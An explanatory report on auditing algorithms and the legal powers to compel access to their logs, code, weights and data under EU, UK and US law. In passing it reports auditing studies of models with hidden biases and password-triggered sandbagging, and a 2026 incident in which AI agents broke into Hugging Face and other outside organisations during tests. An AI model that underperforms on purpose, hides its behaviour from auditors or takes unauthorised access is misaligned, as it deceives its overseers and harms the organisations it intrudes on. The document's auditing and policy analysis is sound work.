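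Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models whose answers to medical questions were biased by the patient's sex, age or race. All three of their white-box tools helped auditors find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Auditors with only queries did best when the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning, which might not happen with a model trained to hide its bias.

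### What applies to simpler algorithms

*Pando* is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary decision system. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no from ten facts, such as the features of a car someone might buy. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. An AI auditor saw a model's decisions in ten random cases and had to predict its decisions in others.

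When models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, their explanations were at least as useful as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the decision improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues warn that a white-box tool can appear to reveal something hidden when the auditor could have learned it just by asking the model, a problem they call the elicitation confounder.

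The auditor in *Pando* couldn't choose its cases, so its access was closer to a log of ten decisions than to query access. An auditor of a deployed system can often make many more queries. If each of the ten facts had only two possible values, 1,024 queries would cover every case, and white-box tools could add nothing about the system's behaviour. With just 11 queries, an auditor could test one applicant, then change each fact in turn to see which changes reverse the decision. So the gain of 3 to 5 points matters mainly when queries are scarce or there are too many possible cases to cover.

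The success of query tools in *AuditBench* doesn't carry over to simple algorithms, because those tools got a language model to write about what it had learned, and a table of prices can't produce text. But the table's weights are easy to read, so the difficulty of interpreting large networks is no reason to withhold the weights of small ones. There is also no obvious equivalent of restoring a sandbagging model's performance with one example, because a pricing policy that punishes undercutting has no hidden ability to restore.

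Hidden triggers are a problem in both conventional code and neural networks. A model that does badly unless it sees a password resembles Volkswagen's defeat device. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may query either system for weeks without setting it off. The trigger is easier to find in conventional code than in the weights of a large neural network.

Training data is probably valuable here too, though simple searches of it may not be. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the data to explain the racial gap in the American health score, but a simple search would not have found the explanation because no document in the data stated it. Incomplete individual records can even be less useful than group totals, as in Zaccour and colleagues' simulation.

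## Which access can a regulator compel?

Few laws give a regulator a general right to audit software. A regulator's powers usually come from a law about a particular subject, such as product safety, online content or competition, so the access it can compel depends on who runs the software and what they use it for.

Two European Union laws expressly regulate algorithms. The AI Act regulates AI much as older laws regulate toys and lifts, and imposes the most duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms, and its strongest powers apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Britain passed two laws in 2023 and 2024 that let regulators order tests. American agencies mostly rely on general investigative powers.

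| Instrument | Access | Main condition | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74(12) | Documentation and training, validation and test data | High-risk system; necessary for the authority's task | National market surveillance authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Source code | High-risk system; other checks exhausted or insufficient | The same |
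| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models, including code and weights | Earlier information insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Data, databases, algorithms and explanations | Very large platform or search engine | European Commission; national coordinators under Article 40 |
| EU Regulation 1/2003 | Information, business records and premises | Competition investigation | European Commission |
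| UK Online Safety Act 2023, section 100 | Information, and a live view of an algorithm or test | Needed for online safety work; proportionate | Ofcom |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, section 69 | A specified test, or a change in the firm's usual conduct | Aimed at the most powerful digital firms | Competition and Markets Authority |
| US civil investigative demands | Documents, written answers and testimony | Civil investigation | Justice Department; Federal Trade Commission |
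| US federal court discovery, Rule 34 | Inspecting, copying, testing or sampling data | Lawsuit under way; relevant and proportionate | Any party to the case |

A petrol station's pricing software falls outside most of this table. The AI Act's high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of petrol or groceries, and a petrol station isn't an online platform. The Commission would have to use Regulation 1/2003, the EU's general law on competition investigations, which lets it demand "all necessary information" and search offices without warning. These powers are broad enough to cover code and logs, but the regulation doesn't mention running a suspect's program.

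### Logs

Regulators have the most power over logs when companies have a standing duty to report, as German petrol stations do. The record then exists before an investigation begins, and a station can't edit it unnoticed afterwards. Most regulators can't rely on such a duty and have to ask for whatever records the company kept.

The AI Act will give regulators more to ask for. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider (the company that develops the system) has a good deal of freedom to choose which events, as long as the log helps people spot risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified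 it. Nothing expressly requires a lender's log to contain each applicant's details, or any log to contain the probabilities needed for Hartline and colleagues' regret test.

*Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system, as aai-institute's *Record Keeping* explains. Six months of records are enough to count refusals by group but may be too few to measure mistakes. ProPublica followed defendants for two years to see who reoffended, and a borrower may repay for three years before defaulting. The law requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, so a regulator could insist that a lender keep its logs until the loans have ended.

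None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030. A bank could install a credit model in early 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never have to meet the logging duty.

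Regulators can also order companies to stop deleting records, though an order can't recover records already deleted. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, can issue such orders for the systems it supervises.

### Queries and tests

Britain has the clearest legal basis for querying an algorithm. In 2021, while Parliament was considering a draft online safety law, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that regulators would need explicit powers to use its six audit methods, which range from reading code to running fake user accounts. The Online Safety Act 2023 supplied many of those powers. Section 100 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a platform to generate information by running a test or demonstration, and lets Ofcom staff watch remotely, in real time, as the algorithm operates. Ofcom could ask a video platform to set up an account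 for an imaginary 13-year-old and watch what it recommends. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before viewing remotely, which could give the platform time to prepare for the test.

Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further by letting the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) require a firm to perform a specified demonstration or test, and to vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users. The CMA could use this second power to order the brief live price cut that can check a frozen copy. But the power is aimed at firms with "strategic market status", a label for the most powerful digital companies, and by the end of 2025 the CMA had given it only to Google and Apple. The CMA would investigate a suspected cartel of petrol stations under the Competition Act 1998, which lets it demand documents and information and search premises but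 gives it no express power to order a test.

In the EU, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, can buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The European Commission's current text of *Article 74* lets them do this remotely for AI systems. This seems to allow an inspector to open an ordinary customer account with an online service and query the live system without telling the company. It is one of the few legal powers well suited to catching a system that behaves better when it detects a test.

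Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated. They can't order tests themselves, but the authority must arrange the requested testing within a reasonable time and involve the requesting body closely.

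American agencies have no comparable general power. Before it sues, the Justice Department can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony, and the Federal Trade Commission has a similar power. Neither agency's statute expressly authorises it to make a company run a program on inputs the agency chooses, although the company may agree to do so. During a lawsuit, Rule 34 of the federal court rules lets each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information, which comes closer to query access. If the other side objects, a judge decides whether the request is relevant and proportionate.

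### Source code, weights and training data

The AI Act restricts access to source code the most. An authority can have "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and datasets that are relevant and necessary to its work. To get the source code, it must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so before then it is hard for an authority to show that it needs the code to assess compliance.

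An auditor loses little by following this ranking for systems that learn, such as the American health score. The ranking works less well for hand-written programs. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, points out that inspecting the source code is usually an effective way to audit simple pricing rules, such as "match competitor A's lowest price, unless it drops below our minimum".

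New York's DNA program shows how the second condition could go wrong. Its documents described a method that the program didn't follow. An authority with the same documents would have had to find the discrepancy by testing before it had good grounds to ask for the code.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Under the process described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office first asks the provider for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* requires the request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover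 or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. Access can include model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. It can extend to everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what they are testing. These are probably the deepest powers of access to AI models that any regulator has.

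The regulation's list doesn't mention training data, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the AI Office can ask about the data in its earlier request for information. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. So the AI Act is most explicit about data for high-risk systems and about weights for general-purpose models. An auditor who needs both for either kind of system has to argue from broader wording.

Many products combine the two, such as a lending tool that a bank's supplier builds on another company's language model. If a national authority can't finish its investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Omnibus makes the AI Office itself the supervisor of most products whose maker also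 built the underlying model, and of AI inside very large platforms. It can use the powers in Article 74 by simple request, which a company may decline, or by binding decision, with daily penalties for refusing.

The Digital Services Act sets no separate condition for access to source code. Under Article 40, a very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms when the Commission or a national coordinator asks. Article 69 lets inspectors demand access and explanations at the company's premises, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms as part of routine monitoring.

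In January 2025, the Commission requested X's internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about further changes until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial interfaces, so that its staff could study content moderation and the spread of posts directly. The preservation order mattered because a recommender can change many times during an investigation, and the version under suspicion may be gone before anyone examines it.

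American courts can order a company to produce source code, but they weigh the need for it against the risk of disclosing it. In 2008, the media company Viacom, which was suing YouTube over pirated videos, asked for the code of the search engine YouTube shared with Google because it suspected that the code favoured infringing videos. The judge refused because Viacom had offered only speculation and the code was extremely valuable. In the same order, he made YouTube hand over logs of what each user had watched, though the two sides later agreed to disguise users' identities.

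### The fight over trading firms' source code

In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed a rule called Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required firms that trade by algorithm to keep their source code and a record of changes to it. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected both without a subpoena, like any other business records.

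Supporters argued that an automated trading firm's code helps explain its trades. Regulators could already inspect order tickets and other trading records without a subpoena, and after a sudden crash they would need to reconstruct events quickly. A subpoena could not recover a relevant version of the code that the firm had already overwritten.

Opponents replied that code, unlike a record of past trades, contains the firm's plans for future ones. A rival who obtained the code could copy the firm's strategy or trade against it. A subpoena gives the firm a chance to object before a judge, and the proposal removed that chance. Firms also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Earlier in 2015, the US government had disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

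The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 so that its commissioners would have to approve each request for code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who voted against it, objected that the agency could still obtain code without a subpoena and warned that other regulators would follow its example. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020 and turned to general principles for managing trading risks. It can still subpoena code in an investigation.

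The case for requiring firms to keep old versions of their code was stronger than the case for letting the regulator inspect those versions without a subpoena. Most objections concerned what would happen after the code left the firm, and keeping old versions doesn't expose them to anyone outside it. A rule that required firms to keep every version, but still required the regulator to get a subpoena to see them, would have met the regulator's most practical need.

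### Does the AI Act reach models that nobody has released?

The scope of the AI Office's new powers came into dispute within months. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

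The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the duties to document a model, evaluate it and report serious incidents apply only once it is on the market. If that reading is right, a regulator can't use Article 92 to compel access to an unreleased research model, because the article gives access to a "general-purpose AI model" and the research model wouldn't legally be one.

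Others read the EU AI Act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models never released to the public. The preamble gives this view some support, because it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

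The exemption for research also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. An unplanned break-in to Hugging Face's servers fits that definition poorly, even though the servers were real.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest it could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Whatever the outcome, the AI Office can examine the models these companies sell. That may not reveal much about the incidents, because a model on sale can behave quite differently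 from an unreleased one tested with weaker safeguards.

### Trade secrets

Companies often answer a demand for access by saying that the algorithm is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it's secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids rivals to steal it and employees to leak it, but doesn't generally excuse the owner from answering a regulator. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 expressly leaves in place any duty to disclose information to public authorities.

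Trade secrecy matters more after a regulator has obtained information than when it demands it. In the United States, a federal official who reveals a trade secret without authorisation commits a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses a secret it had promised to keep.

The AI Act's procedures are meant to protect secrets while still letting an accused company defend itself. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission has to check the expert's security arrangements, and it considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission builds a case on another firm's confidential documents, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full, but can't show them to the company. American courts order similar restrictions,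 and often confine source code to a computer with no internet connection. These arrangements let a regulator use secret evidence, but the public usually can't check its conclusions.

### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements restrict what governments may demand. Software exporters wanted protection from countries that might make foreign companies hand over their code in return for market access, and a regulator's request for code can formally look much like that demand.

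The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids a government from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software from another member country. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code". But regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

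A competition authority could demand a foreign seller's code once it had opened a case. A law that required every seller to deposit its code before entering the market would be much harder to defend. A rule like the CFTC's original proposal would fall in between, because it would make firms keep code for inspection without tying the duty to a particular case. Whether such a rule could be defended would depend on how specific an "inspection" has to be.

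The exceptions vary between agreements. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain has a broader ban, which isn't limited to conditions for entering the market. It exempts courts, competition authorities preventing or remedying a distortion of competition, and regulators protecting people's safety online. The Trans-Pacific agreement, now called the CPTPP, has no such exception for investigations, but its ban covers only mass-market software and only conditions for importing, distributing, selling or using it.

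Source-code clauses in trade agreements cover little else that an auditor uses. A test on inputs the regulator chooses doesn't require source code, and neither does a demand for logs or training data. Whether model weights count as source code is unsettled. The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, saying it wanted to keep room to regulate technology companies.

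### When no amount of access proves a cartel

A regulator might obtain all of this material and still be unable to prove that a cartel broke the law, because American law forbids agreements rather than collusion as such. EU law similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Chen explains that American and EU courts have long treated it as lawful for firms to coordinate tacitly, keeping prices high by watching and reacting to one another.

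Suppose both sellers in the nine-state market use the policy that punishes undercutting once. They might have independently installed profit-maximising programs that each learned the policy, or their managers might have met and agreed to install it. The price logs and the frozen policies' answers to every query would be identical in both cases, but the sellers would have broken the law only in the second. The code and training records might show that someone wrote the punishment rule by hand, which would be suspicious but wouldn't show that the managers had talked to each other.

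American courts usually require evidence that tends to rule out independent action, typically some kind of communication. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, summarised by DLA Piper, that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". On this view, a prosecutor needs to know what the people who chose the software understood about it, including whether its terms of service disclosed to them that competitors' confidential data went into the same model. In January 2026, the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online used-car auctions. Engineers and data scientists are well placed to be the next whistleblowers, since they can see how a pricing tool works and may know why their employer bought it.

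Agencies can demand evidence about an algorithm before they sue, but private plaintiffs generally can't. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an American court will dismiss a claim that alleges only parallel prices, without other facts that make an agreement plausible. Customers may therefore need evidence of an agreement before they can use discovery to obtain it. This helps explain why some algorithmic pricing cases ended before anyone examined the software. Since January 2026, plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

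Behavioural evidence can be more useful where the law doesn't require an agreement. In a British market investigation, the CMA can order changes when features of a market harm competition, even if no firm has broken the law. Proof that the sellers' software punishes price cuts would be directly relevant to whether competition is being harmed. Behavioural evidence can also be more useful under European discrimination law, as in the Dutch childcare cases.

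Legislators could also make the behaviour itself unlawful. Hartline and colleagues describe a rule under which sellers would bring their programs to the regulator's premises, or upload them to a cloud service, to take a standard test. A program that failed would be illegal, whatever its owner had intended or agreed to. Hartline and colleagues think the decision would belong under the rule of reason, which looks more widely at purpose and effects, if the regulator instead chose inputs to suit each market, or read the code and judged how competitive it was in context. A standard test would be quicker and more predictable, but sellers would know in advance what they had to pass, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

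## Which access can researchers, defendants and affected people get?

Someone without a regulator's powers can record what an algorithm shows the public, use a legal right to data or an explanation, ask a court for the code, or sign a contract with the auditee. Public outputs are the easiest to get, although the algorithm's owner can make collecting them risky.

### Collecting what the software shows

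Consumer Reports' *New Paper*, which introduces the American consumer group's study of legal barriers to auditing, describes three ways to audit an algorithm from its outputs. In scraping, a program visits a site repeatedly and saves what the site displays. In a sock puppet audit, the auditor creates fake accounts with chosen characteristics and compares what the site shows each one. In a crowdsourced audit, volunteers give the auditor records of their own use.

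Scraping and donated records produce a log. A fake account lets the auditor query the live policy, but that policy isn't frozen, so two accounts may see different prices only because the price changed between their visits. To control for this, auditors run the accounts at the same time and add a pair of identical accounts. If the identical accounts see different prices for 3% of products, and two accounts that differ only in location see different prices for 8%, location explains about 5 of the 8 percentage points. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, used controls of this kind and found personalised prices or search results on nine of 16 shopping and travel sites.

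Scraping can also reveal who probably uses pricing software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) collected four months of prices for 1,641 best-selling products. They identified more than 500 sellers whose prices followed competitors' so closely that software was probably setting them. But a scraped log has no sales or propensities, so it isn't enough to calculate a seller's regret.

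In the United States, the main legal worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Some prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate it. Researchers Mislove and Wilson wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by creating fake employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms forbade. With other plaintiffs, they asked a federal court to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the judge decided that breaking a public website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. He dismissed the case without ruling on free speech, because the researchers no longer had anything to fear from the Act. Other courts don't have to follow his interpretation.

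The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The test is whether a person is allowed to access that part of the computer, regardless of motive. The Court did not decide whether a contract can bar access or only a technical barrier such as a password can. Someone who scrapes public pages therefore faces less legal risk under the Act than an auditor who uses a fake account to get past a login page.

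Breach of contract remains a risk even where there is no crime. The data company hiQ persuaded a federal appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the Act. Later that year a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Platforms can also close an auditor's account. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Zaccour and colleagues report that the German group AlgorithmWatch ended its investigation of Instagram under pressure from Facebook.

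Platforms have also cut back the tools they offer researchers. X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It covers only very large platforms and search engines, and only research on "systemic risks" in the Union, such as illegal content, interference with elections and harm to children. The table is based on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

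| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research institution |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |
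| Publication | No specific duty | Researchers must publish their results free of charge |

The list of risks includes discrimination and threats to "a high level of consumer protection". A study of the pricing software that sellers use on Amazon might therefore qualify, but a study of petrol stations' pricing software would not.

The right to public data has existed for longer, and platforms differ widely in how they have treated it. A tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin collects researchers' own reports of their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These figures depend on who chose to report, and approval doesn't guarantee good data. Researchers who compared the supplied data with what they could scrape have repeatedly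 found gaps. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that platforms can still decide which formats, account types and historical records count as public. An auditor can check for missing records by taking a random sample of visible posts and looking them up in the supplied data.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One was that X's terms banned scraping and its application process further hindered researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X has since promised free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). According to ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, X must also provide appropriate volumes of data and avoid rejecting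 eligible researchers by mistake. X has six months from July 2026 to make these changes. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit its own compliance.

The route to non-public data opened in late October 2025, when a delegated act (a set of detailed rules under the main law) came into force, but it has produced very little so far. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), two of the first applicants, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to return, reports of offensive content, and the internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on the day the portal opened and received a rejection on 19 February 2026.

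The application failed five of seven criteria. The regulator found that the team hadn't proved that its members were researchers or that they were independent of commercial interests, hadn't shown that it could keep the data secure, and hadn't justified the data and periods it wanted. It also hadn't explained well enough what it would publish without exposing personal data. Some failures were clerical. The applicants all worked full time at Dutch universities, but their proof of employment wasn't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides because TikTok has its European base in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared something like a grant proposal. They concluded that they needed an institutional legal filing, with help from the university's lawyers and its data protection and security officers.

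Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Without extensions, the time limit for the latest of these would have run out around 10 September. On 16 September, Bruns told a conference in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that regulators hadn't approved any. The backlog falls mostly on the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The costs are hardest on researchers without funding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how they often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the application.

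A researcher who is refused access has few ways to challenge the refusal. The Commission looks for patterns of obstruction by platforms but doesn't rule on single cases. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the case law hasn't settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court.

If applications start to succeed, the most valuable material may be the platforms' own experiments. Platforms constantly show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users to see which works better, and researchers have asked for the results. Because each user's version was chosen at random, these data solve the same problem as recorded propensities in a price log. But Article 40(4) gives access to data, not to the recommender itself, so a researcher who wants to know what it would show an imaginary 13-year-old still needs a fake account.

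### An explanation of one's own case

People can sometimes find out how an algorithm handled their own case. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. When she asked the agency how it had reached that result, it said its method was a trade secret.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula doesn't satisfy the law. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data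 would have changed the result.

The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method secret, and that a country can't exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation altogether. But the applicant has no automatic right to see them. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may learn.

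The explanation the Court had in mind resembles the answer to a query. If the invented lender told a refused applicant that an income €3,000 higher would have secured the loan, she would learn how the policy treats one application similar to hers. She couldn't tell whether the lender asks the same of applicants in the other group. She also couldn't check the answer, because the lender would run the query and report the result itself.

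People can pool the data they receive. In the German project OpenSCHUFA, volunteers requested their credit records from the agency SCHUFA and donated them for analysis. Such a collection can expose odd scores, but people who suspect a mistake are more likely to take part, so it gives a poor estimate of how common mistakes are.

The right also applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If an official gives real thought to each case and the software only advises, the applicant may have no right to this explanation.

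### Three requests to see inside a program

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether a household qualifies for discounted power. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, believed the program was rejecting some eligible people, including certain widowed pensioners. In 2018 Civio requested the source code under freedom of information law. Spain's transparency council granted it technical descriptions and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal on intellectual property and security grounds.

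In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code. It reasoned that citizens must be able to check a program that determines their rights, as they can check other rules that public bodies apply. The state's copyright was a weak objection, since the program belonged to a public body and had no commercial rival. The Court also didn't accept that a general fear of hackers justified secrecy, and observed that outside scrutiny can make software safer. These arguments would be weaker against a private lender, which has competitors and isn't subject to freedom of information law.

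In New Jersey, a private company did own the program. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, linked him to a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code so that their experts could test whether the program did what its maker claimed. The company offered the supervised pen-and-paper reading mentioned earlier, with a liability of $1 million if anything leaked. It also estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines.

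The trial judge refused Pickett's request, but in *State v. Pickett* (2021) an appeals court ordered the company to disclose the code and related documents, under an order protecting their confidentiality. The court reasoned that a defendant can't properly challenge novel scientific evidence if only its developer can examine how it works. Published studies had found TrueAllele reliable, but people connected with the company had taken part in many of them. The defence had also brought an expert who explained what an inspection might find, and the court could point to New York's FST, where access to the code had exposed an undisclosed function. (An AI model could now read 170,000 lines in a day, but an order that forbids copying the code might also prevent a reviewer from giving it to another company's model.)

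*State v. Loomis* (2016) had the opposite outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing in part that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the program weighed his answers. The state's Supreme Court denied the request and left the method secret.

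The court reasoned mainly that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, because it came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Instead of ordering disclosure, the court required future reports to carry a written warning that the method is secret and that studies have questioned the scores' fairness to minorities. It also said that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

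The first reason is weak. A person can confirm that every answer on a form is right without knowing whether the program combines them sensibly. The second is stronger if the score had no effect, but nobody can observe how much a score influences a judge. However, the code might not have given Loomis the most useful evidence. ProPublica had measured COMPAS's unequal error rates two months earlier from the scores and later arrests, without seeing any code.

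Courts seem more willing to grant access when the software's output is central to the case and the request is specific. Pickett wanted to test a program that supplied evidence of his guilt, and his expert could explain how to test it. Loomis was challenging software output that was one of several factors in his sentencing.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Auditors hired by the organization they audit don't need a court order, but their contract determines what they can see. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires many employers to hire such auditors. An employer can't use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the results.

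The auditor usually works from historical data on how the tool treated past applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If the invented lender were an employer and its approvals were job interviews, it would select 52% of group B and 69% of group A, an impact ratio of 0.75. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

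This audit uses only records, so it measures a gap without explaining it. The auditor does not have to query the tool, read its code or check whether the people the tool selected did the job well. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

The rules also let several employers pool their data, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Other employers use the same tool to screen a total of 9,000 men and 9,000 women and select 40% of each. The pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 39% for women, an impact ratio of 0.93, though the first employer's ratio is 0.5.

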